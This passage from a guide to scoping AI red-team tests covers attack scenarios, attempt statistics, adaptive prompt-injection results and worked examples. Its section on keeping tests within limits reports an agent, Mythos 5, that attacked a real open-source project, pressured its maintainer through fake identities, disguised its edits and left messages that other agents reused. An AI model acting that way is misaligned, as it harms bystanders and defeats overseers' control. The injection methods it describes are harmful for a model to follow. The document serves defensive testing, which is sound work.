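Once the team has chosen a risk scenario, it needs a plan for bringing that scenario about. In STEP 7 of its guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute divides this work into three parts. The planner lists what the team could test in each component (STEP 7-1), then the possible environments and access points (STEP 7-2). In STEP 7-3, the planner combines these options into attack scenarios, each a brief description of where an attacker starts and which methods they use.

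The planner can change the general test policy for a particular scenario. For example, testers might attack the live system as outsiders in one scenario and examine the development system with full knowledge of it in another. If an attack would be too difficult to justify given the level of risk, the guide allows a simulation or a document review instead.

Each story has to get past the system's defences, so the planner asks three questions in the order in which an attack would meet them:

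1. Can the malicious input get through the checks before the model, or into a source that the model reads?
2. Does it make the model produce harmful output?
3. Does that output get through the checks after the model, and what damage does it then do?

The guide works through these questions for the three example risks in its grid of usage patterns and perspectives.

| Risk | Before the model | The model's output | After the model |
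|---|---|---|---|
| The system runs commands that the model writes | Test whether a malicious prompt reaches the model | Test whether the model writes a command that the developers did not expect | Test whether the system runs it, and investigate the damage |
| An assistant reveals a colleague's confidential information | Check whether the database holds more about staff than it needs to | Pose as a member of staff and ask for the information | Test whether the answer reaches the attacker |
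| Answers are unfair to certain groups | Check the training data for bias | Test whether the model gives unfair answers instead of refusing | Test whether these answers reach users |

Two entries in the second column are inspections. If the database turns out to contain staff home addresses for no good reason, the organisation can delete them before anyone writes an attack.

The answers to the three questions also show where a defence worked. As with the stages of the planted review, the success rates multiply. An attack that gets through the input filter half the time, changes the model's output 4% of the time and gets through the output filter a quarter of the time succeeds in 0.5% of attempts. If the supplier replaces the model with one whose output the attack changes 40% of the time, the success rate rises to 5%, even with the same filters.

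This multiplication works only if the team measured all three rates with the same inputs. An attacker might get an instruction past the filter by disguising it in code, but the model may then fail to understand it. If the team takes the filter's rate from disguised inputs and the model's rate from plain ones, it will overestimate the danger.

### The parts of an objective

The garden shop's objective for the planted review was to get an invented customer's address sent to the team's server. The objective limited attempts and time, but another tester could still misunderstand it, so a complete objective has seven parts.

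The *asset* is the invented address. The *attacker* is a customer with one ordinary account who has never seen the system prompt. The *access* is the review form on the staging copy. A tester who edits the shop's product pages instead is testing an attack by a supplier, which may be worth testing but is a different objective.

The *success criterion* has to settle doubtful cases in advance. The team might count an address that arrives encoded, but not one that appears only on the screen of the customer it belongs to. The *number of attempts* should come from the failure rate the shop could tolerate. The *evidence* includes the review, the passage the search retrieved, the model's answer, the model's version and the server log entry, which the team needs to prove that the address left the shop.

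The *stopping rule* covers problems during the exercise as well as running out of time. In STEP 5, the Japan AI Safety Institute has the team agree beforehand on criteria for stopping or continuing, and on how to repair anything that breaks. It also asks the team to plan its response to a real attack during the exercise, because staff may dismiss one as part of the test. If the team finds an urgent and critical vulnerability, it must tell the people responsible immediately, without waiting for the report.

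The OWASP AI Exchange adds that a team should decide which outcomes it can accept before it runs the test. It recommends leaving out attacks whose success would be acceptable, but keeping a record of them in case the system or the organisation's tolerance changes. In one of its examples, a user persuades a car dealer's chatbot to quote a price. Whether this matters depends on whether the price would be legally binding, which the dealer's lawyer can answer before the test. If an attack succeeds but sets off an alert, the team may still accept the risk, depending on whether staff would respond quickly enough to limit harm such as data theft.

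The test plan should also set minimum coverage. The OWASP AI Exchange calls for specifying which parts of the system the team will test, how deeply, and with how many inputs or documents. A team that sets these minimums after testing will be tempted to match them to what it tested.

### How many attempts are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

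1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For an attack that works 1% of the time, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 attempts.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the success rate when a team finds nothing. If all 300 attempts fail, the team solves (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 to find the success rate *p* at which 300 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. The result, *p* ≈ 0.0099, is the 95% upper bound, roughly 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

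| Attempts | Chance of seeing a 1% attack at least once | 95% upper bound if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 0.1% |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often the situation arises. If the assistant retrieves a planted review 200 times a day, a rate just under 1% would leak about two addresses a day. If the shop could tolerate one leak in ten days, the rate would have to be below 0.05%, and showing this would take about 6,000 attempts without a success. The team might do better to block outside images, because it can check that the block works in a few minutes.

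Stopping at the first success saves time but tends to inflate the estimated success rate. A team that stops after one success in 40 attempts might report a rate of 2.5%. If many teams did this with an attack whose true rate was 1%, their estimates would average about 4.7%, because teams that happened to succeed early would report very high rates. A team can stop at the first success if it only needs to know whether an attack is possible, but to estimate a rate it should fix the number of attempts in advance and complete them all.

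### Attackers who learn from each attempt

These formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects the next. An adaptive attacker violates both assumptions. Suppose one wording in 1,000 works 80% of the time and the others never work. A team that tries 300 random wordings once each has a 79% chance of finding nothing, and it would then report an upper bound of 1%. That bound is correct for random wordings, but an attacker who studies each refusal may find the wording that works and then succeed 80% of the time. Earlier attempts can also make later ones less likely to succeed. If a supplier blocks an account after 20 suspicious messages, the remaining 280 attempts test only the block.

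*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* measured how much adaptation can matter. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the tests in January 2025. Its staff used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich in which an agent meets indirect injections while doing ordinary tasks such as handling emails. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

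The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace, and tested them on other tasks in the same workplace. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other workplaces, even though they weren't designed for them.

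CAISI also compared five harmful actions: sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, forwarding a login code, sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and stealing and deleting the user's five largest files before demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual actions varied widely. Running the malicious program succeeded often and had severe consequences. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it, since it would do far more damage than a harmless email. An objective should therefore name one harmful action, and the report should give a separate success rate for each action.

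After 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of 25 straight failures would be less than one in a billion, and the average would have been almost exactly 100%. Probably some attacks nearly always worked and others hardly ever did. For example, four attacks that always succeed within 25 attempts and one that never does would also average 80%. A team therefore can't get a reliable estimate by putting an average rate into the formula.

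The model is more than two years old, so the percentages are of historical interest. The gap between old and newly written attacks is the more lasting result. An objective that allows 300 attempts should specify how many the testers may use to revise their attacks.

### Keeping a test within its limits

An AI agent taking part in a test may attack something outside it. This happened in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 cyber evaluation, in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The institute had given them internet access to download tools.

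UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, researched its maintainers, and created several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. The institute's security staff did not notice the problem until 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when they detected data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

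According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included such actions. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The institute identified several causes that a better scope could have prevented. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted limits. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the evaluation. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and did not reassess that risk soon enough as the models improved.

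The agents had no explicit instruction to leave real people alone, but such an instruction might not have been enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the institute replayed the incident with simulated responses, so that nothing reached the real internet. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, the model continued the attack in every run, although when asked separately, it usually recognised that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

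With only twenty-five runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers also note that operators would normally put such a limit in the system prompt or the user's instructions, which a model might respect more. But even the lowest of these rates is too high for a test that could harm strangers, so the network has to enforce the limits as well.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. Evaluators now have to justify internet access each time, and they check that an agent can solve the task by the intended route.

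A red team for an ordinary product can easily adopt the same precautions. It can list the addresses that the test system may contact and block everything else, send all emails to its own mailboxes, and have someone watch the exercise with the authority to stop it. These precautions are necessary even when only the product contains an agent, because a successful attack on an assistant that can send email will make it send one.

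### A worked example: a clinic's assistant

Suppose a clinic has an AI assistant for its doctors, nurses and receptionists. It runs on a commercial model, searches both the clinic's internal documents and the letters and photos that patients upload, and can send email without anyone's approval. Patients can't chat with it. The clinic has ten tester-days to test it before launch.

The team begins with what it can leave out.

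| Excluded | Reason | Review if |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or copying of the model | The supplier owns and hosts it | The clinic runs its own model |
| Poisoning or extraction of the clinic's training data | The clinic trains nothing, and its contract bars the supplier from training on its data | The contract or a data-sharing setting changes |
| Patients typing instructions into the chat | Only staff have access | The clinic opens the chat to patients |
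| Fooling an image classifier | No component classifies scans or photos | Someone adds automatic diagnosis |
| Help with weapons | Only staff can ask, and the supplier tests for it | The supplier reports an incident |

None of these reasons excludes instructions hidden in an upload, since patients write the uploads and the assistant reads them.

To score the remaining risks, the clinic's managers choose a unit of harm: one appointment reminder sent to the wrong patient. They then judge how many misdirected reminders each harm would equal. These comparisons are uncomfortable to make, but they put the scores on a ratio scale, so the team can multiply each score by the expected number of events. The numbers below are invented, and the ratings column shows what a workshop might have produced on scales from 1 to 5.

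| Risk scenario | Events a year | Harm per event | Expected harm a year | Likelihood × impact ratings | Can anyone undo it? | Test days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upload makes the assistant email patients' records to an outsider | 0.05–1 | 1,000 | 50–1,000 | 2 × 5 = 10 | No | 4 |
| A nurse gets a dose from a withdrawn guideline | 0.1–2 | 500 | 50–1,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Perhaps not | 3 |
| The assistant emails a test result to a patient with a similar name | 2–20 | 20 | 40–400 | 4 × 3 = 12 | No | 2 |
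| A receptionist reads notes that only doctors may see | 1–10 | 5 | 5–50 | 3 × 2 = 6 | No | 1 |
| The assistant sends a patient a rude email | 5–50 | 1 | 5–50 | 5 × 2 = 10 | Mostly, with an apology | 1 |
| An upload causes very long answers and a large bill | 0.5–5 | 2 | 1–10 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Yes | 1 |

The ratings rank a rude email as equal in seriousness to the theft of patients' records and more serious than a wrong dose, although the estimated expected harm from a wrong dose is at least ten times that from a rude email. The ranges for the records and the dose are identical, so the team can't tell which risk is larger, but it doesn't need to because there is time for both.

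Testing the three largest risks takes nine days. To decide what to test on the last day, the team compares the receptionist's access with the rude email. Both have the same expected harm, but a disclosure to the receptionist can't be undone, so the team tests her access. This test needs only a few direct queries to the search index under her login. The clinic caps its monthly bill with the supplier without fully testing long answers.

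The team then applies STEP 7 to the theft of records. Anyone who registers as a patient can upload a file, so the upload page is the access point. The attacker could hide instructions in a referral letter, a photographed note, or a file's name. For each version, the team asks whether the instructions get through the virus scanner and the conversion to text, whether the model then tries to email another patient's records, and whether the mail software blocks the email. The discussion shows that the developers' plan to allow emails only to registered patients wouldn't help, because the attacker is a registered patient and can have the records sent to their own address.

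The team can make the test for similar names smaller by testing only pairs of patients whose names are alike. The clinic expects to send 10,000 emails a year, about 200 of them to patients who have a near-namesake. If 2 to 20 results a year go to the wrong person, and almost all of these mistakes involve near-namesakes, the error rate among those 200 emails is about 1% to 10%. Across all emails, the rate is only 0.02% to 0.2%, so the team would need up to 15,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake. With only similar names, it needs up to 300.

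The finished objectives look like this:

| Part | Records sent to an outsider | Dose from a withdrawn guideline | Result sent to the wrong patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Records of 50 invented patients | The safety of a patient who receives the dose | Test results of 60 pairs of invented patients with similar names |
| Attacker | A registered patient without inside help | None: a nurse with an ordinary question | None: a busy receptionist |
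| Access | The upload page; testers may read the filter rules while preparing | The staff chat, after testers replace 30 guidelines with newer versions | The staff chat |
| Success criterion | Any part of another patient's record arrives in the attacker's mailbox; unsent drafts count separately | The answer gives the old dose without a warning that it is out of date | One patient's result arrives in another patient's mailbox |
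| Number of attempts | Two days of revising attacks, then 300 fresh runs of each of the three best | Ten differently worded questions per guideline, 300 in all | Five requests per pair, 300 in all |
| Evidence | The upload, the retrieved text, the email command and the email received | The question, the answer, the version of each retrieved document and a pharmacist's judgement | The request, the retrieved records and the email received |
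| Stopping rule | After the planned runs or four days | After 300 questions or three days; report at once if the live system has the same fault | After 300 requests or two days |
| Result that blocks the launch | Any record delivered | Any dose that the pharmacist considers dangerous | Any result delivered to the wrong patient |

All three tests run on a staging copy whose mail server delivers only to the team's mailboxes. A member of the clinic's IT staff watches and stops the testing if a real patient's data appears or the system tries to contact an address not on the list. For minimum coverage, the team must try an attack through each file type the upload page accepts and include guidelines from every department.

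The 300 questions about doses amount to closer to 30 independent cases, because the ten questions about each guideline may all pass or fail together, depending on whether the search index has kept an old version of it. If no question produces an old dose, the 95% upper bound on the share of guidelines with this fault is about 10%, not the 1% that 300 independent cases would give. Testing more guidelines would improve that figure, but repeating the same questions wouldn't. If the clinic has only 80 guidelines, someone could check every one of them in the index.

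If none of the hidden instructions works in 300 runs, each of those three attacks probably succeeds less than 1% of the time. A patient who keeps trying for a month might still write a better attack, so the clinic could require staff to approve any email containing a patient's record, whatever the test shows. The team lists rude emails in the report as untested, along with any upload formats and departments it didn't reach.

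## How well scopes match real failures

The clinic's assistant could pass all three of its tests and still harm a patient in a way nobody had listed. The team can judge its choice of tests only by comparing them with the failures that later occur, at the clinic and elsewhere. Companies rarely publish both a scope and the failures that followed it, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Early exercises were hard to judge because their aims varied so much. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues reviewed industry exercises and the research literature. They found that exercises differed in their purpose, what the team tested, who took part, what resources they had, and which decisions the results informed. The purpose was often vague. If a company tests its chatbot "for safety" and the chatbot later leaks an address, outsiders can't tell whether the test missed the leak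 or never covered privacy.

### Microsoft's experience with more than 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out by October 2024, covering over 100 products. Kumar and colleagues drew their eight lessons from the same operations, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence.

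The team describes a finding by the system it tested, the actor it imitated, the techniques it used, the weakness that made the failure possible, and the impact. Here are two of its cases in that form:

| Part | Image case | Video case |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model that reads images and text | An application that processes video with generative AI |
| Actor | A hostile user | A hostile user |
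| Technique | Put the forbidden request on an image | Upload a file that exploits a known software flaw |
| Weakness | Too little safety training | An outdated version of FFmpeg, an open-source video program |
| Impact | Content that could help someone break the law | Access to internal resources, with higher privileges |

In the image case, the model usually refused when testers typed the request but often complied when the same kind of request appeared in an image. A team that tested only typed messages would have thought the model much safer than it was.

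The flaw in the video case was *server-side request forgery*, in which an outsider gets a server to contact addresses that the outsider can't reach. It had nothing to do with AI, so a red team that sent the model thousands of jailbreaks would never have found it. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment.

Several of the lessons concern attacks that a scope can leave out. For example, if a small model can't read Base64, testing it with Base64-encoded instructions is pointless. Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend trying simple attacks before ones that need gradients. They cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a phishing detector. The pages' creators had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

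The paper gives good evidence of what an experienced team can find, but it doesn't show what the team missed. It gives no count of findings by type and doesn't compare the findings with later failures of the same products. The five cases are illustrations, and the products date from 2024 or earlier.

### Gaps in ATLAS

Microsoft's five cases also provide a small test of MITRE ATLAS, because the team labelled its techniques with ATLAS or ATT&CK entries where it could. ATLAS has entries for the main technique in both the image case and the case where testers built an automated phone scammer. The team labelled all three techniques in the video case with ATT&CK entries. ATLAS has its own entries for two of them, scanning a system and exploiting a public-facing application, but neither would lead a team to suspect an outdated video program in particular.

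The other two cases involve no attacker. In one, testers asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without mentioning gender, and counted how often it depicted each as a man or a woman. In the other, testers played a person in distress. The only numbered ATLAS entry in either case describes how the testers reached the model. A team that used only ATLAS would have had no reason to run either test, though this isn't a defect in ATLAS, because it is a catalogue of attacks.

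MITRE's taxonomy has been slow to cover attacks on agents. A team that used the September 2025 version lacked the techniques that MITRE added over the next two months, and the OpenClaw incidents then revealed more. These additions show how incomplete the older versions were, but neither they nor outside comparisons such as Cisco's establish how much is still missing.

### Where votes and incidents disagree

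OWASP's 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications directly compares expert opinion with incidents. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but for this one the project leaders collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the security company ReversingLabs. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for their classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the experts.

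*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security testing vendor Invicti, quotes the document at length and describes the main agreements and disagreements.

| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Incidents alone | Final rank | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | High | High | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | High | High | 3 | 6 |
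| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 7 | 9 |

The final order can't be a weighted average of ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure came second on both, it would average 2 and take first place. OWASP presumably combined scores or tiers instead, so readers can't tell from the final ranks how much the vote and the incident data differed.

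According to the OWASP document quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the count for prompt injection is low because teams fight it hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If so, the count is a poor guide to the risk for a system without those defences. Suppose 1,000 shops each face one planted review a year and their filters stop 99% of them. The record would contain at most ten incidents, but a shop without a filter would face a risk up to 100 times higher than that record suggests.

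This explanation is plausible but hard to check. The count would also be low if attackers rarely tried, if victims didn't notice, or if the classifiers sorted incidents by result. An injected instruction that leaks an address might then count as sensitive information disclosure. Counts of blocked attempts would help distinguish these explanations.

Misinformation showed the widest gap. OWASP says this is because a model's wrong answer can now lead directly to a wrong action. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical security flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. Security staff may also rank misinformation low because it needs no attacker and they often see it as someone else's job. The incident data, on the other hand, may overstate how common misinformation is, since false answers are fairly easy to notice. When a chatbot invents a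 court ruling, for example, the judge and the opposing lawyer both have a reason to look it up.

A scoping team can learn more from the two measures than from the final ranking. If the garden shop tested only the top five risks, it would drop misinformation, even though bad weedkiller advice is one of the worst things its assistant could produce. It makes more sense to consider any risk that ranks high on either measure, then check it against the system map.

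### Why quiet attacks leave few records

An incident enters a public database only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and reports it. Suppose harmful false answers and model extractions each occur 1,000 times. If people notice half of the false answers and 2% of the extractions, and report a tenth of what they notice, the database will contain 50 false answers and two extractions. A team relying on the database would conclude that false answers were 25 times as common as extractions.

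Extraction is hard to notice because the owner still has the model and the attacker's queries can look like a customer's. Anthropic could count the exchanges in its distillation cases because it had the server logs and staff to analyse them, but smaller providers may have neither. Vulnerability databases are also a poor place to look for such attacks because they mostly record faults in particular products, and distillation can work on a product without such faults.

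Poisoning can go unrecorded because a backdoor does nothing visible until its trigger appears. It can also be recorded in the wrong category. If the garden shop's assistant repeats a false claim, planted in a review, that a slug killer is safe for dogs, the shop may record a wrong answer and never look for the review. It would then count the attack as misinformation rather than poisoning.

New reporting rules may make the record of incidents more uneven. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn the authorities of a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. But Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that the law governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. If a shop gives a sound product too many permissions, the loss may never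 appear in these reports. Teams should therefore not exclude an attack just because they find no incidents of it. They should also ask who would gain from the attack and how the organisation would notice it.

### Ordinary security failures and the model

Many practitioners think AI-specific attacks get too much attention. In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, Van Tuyl (2026) reports that his team mostly finds old mistakes repeated in AI systems. Companies connect a chatbot to email, customer records and code, and give it more access than it needs. He cites the theft of data through Salesloft's Drift chatbot, where the chatbot mattered because of the access its credentials gave. The attackers obtained credentials in one environment, stole access tokens and used them to reach other companies' data.

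Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, similarly argues that the hardest problems now lie outside the model, according to Constantin. The incident data gives this view some support. Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity, quoted in a press release from OWASP (2026), calls excessive agency the risk for which expert opinion most clearly matches the incidents. However, Van Tuyl's employer sells security assessments, Wilson works for a security company and Bargury's company sponsors the project. Consultants also tend to find the kinds of problem clients hire them to look for.

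The usual reply is that attackers often exploit these excessive permissions through the model. A Japanese column, NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), quotes an example from OWASP. An attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form, and a user's model reads it and uses that user's credentials to do things the attacker could not have done directly. Van Tuyl himself mentions an attack on the coding assistant Cline that combined indirect prompt injection with a weakness in the software supply chain.

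One of Microsoft's operations exploited weaknesses in both the model and the system around it. The testers first used prompt injections in a less common language to learn the names of internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A more resistant model might have stopped the first two steps, and stricter permissions might have stopped the last.

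Both sides can therefore cite many of the same incidents. If a hidden instruction makes the garden shop's office assistant email out the customer list, one analyst may blame the injection and another the unrestricted email tool. Fixing either would have prevented the leak, so a count of causes depends partly on which one each analyst records.

The practitioners have a stronger argument about what to fix first. A rule that blocks outside email addresses works every time and takes minutes to check, while training a model to resist prompt injection only makes attacks less likely to succeed. This difference doesn't show which cause does more damage overall. It also doesn't justify leaving the model out of the tests, because some harmful actions use permissions that the assistant needs.

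Larry Maccherone, a software founder whom ReversingLabs quotes, objects to restricting agents in this way. He argues that an agent needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that companies should improve feedback instead of adding approval steps. He has a point about approvals, because people learn to click through them. But software can stop a refund assistant from paying out more than an order cost without making the assistant less useful.

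### Checking a scope

A simple way to check a scope is to leave part of the testing time unplanned. A team with ten days might reserve two for testers to follow up anything odd. Suppose the eight planned days produce four serious findings and the two open days produce three. The open days then yield three times as many serious findings per day, which suggests that the plan targeted the wrong things, although seven findings are too few to be sure.

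A second team can also write its own scope from the same system map without seeing the first. The overlap gives a rough estimate of what both teams missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. If one team lists 30 risk scenarios, the other lists 24, and 18 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40.

Together the teams have listed 36 scenarios, so about four are missing. If only six scenarios had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 120, and the teams would have missed 72 of them.

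The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to think of. Two teams of security engineers tend to think of the same attacks and overlook the same harms, which makes the estimate too low. The second team should therefore include people with other backgrounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that language models could judge simple matters such as hate speech, but that medicine and cybersecurity needed human experts. They also tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models' safety behaviour carried over surprisingly well from English, but the researchers did not determine whether this holds for languages with less training data.

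Sharing a list of what the team didn't test lets people outside the team check the scope too. The clinic could tell its staff that nobody tested rude emails or uploads in certain formats, and a receptionist might reply that patients send files in one of those formats every day. Any public version should be less specific, since an exact list of untested formats would help an attacker.

The team should also check the scope against incidents that happen after it was written. It could collect the next 20 reported failures of similar assistants and check whether any planned test would have revealed each one. If the tests would have revealed 15, the scope covered 75% of them, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. This check provides little evidence about extraction or poisoning, because few such incidents are reported publicly.

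The scope needs another review when the system or a catalogue changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attacking and fixing, and warn that a fix can create new risks. If the clinic tells its assistant to be wary of old guidelines, for example, the assistant may start refusing to give doses that are still correct. OWASP widened "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" in its 2026 list, and the new category includes tool descriptions and retrieved policy documents. The garden shop planned its leakage test around the refund rules in its system prompt, so it should now add the descriptions of its refund and order tools.
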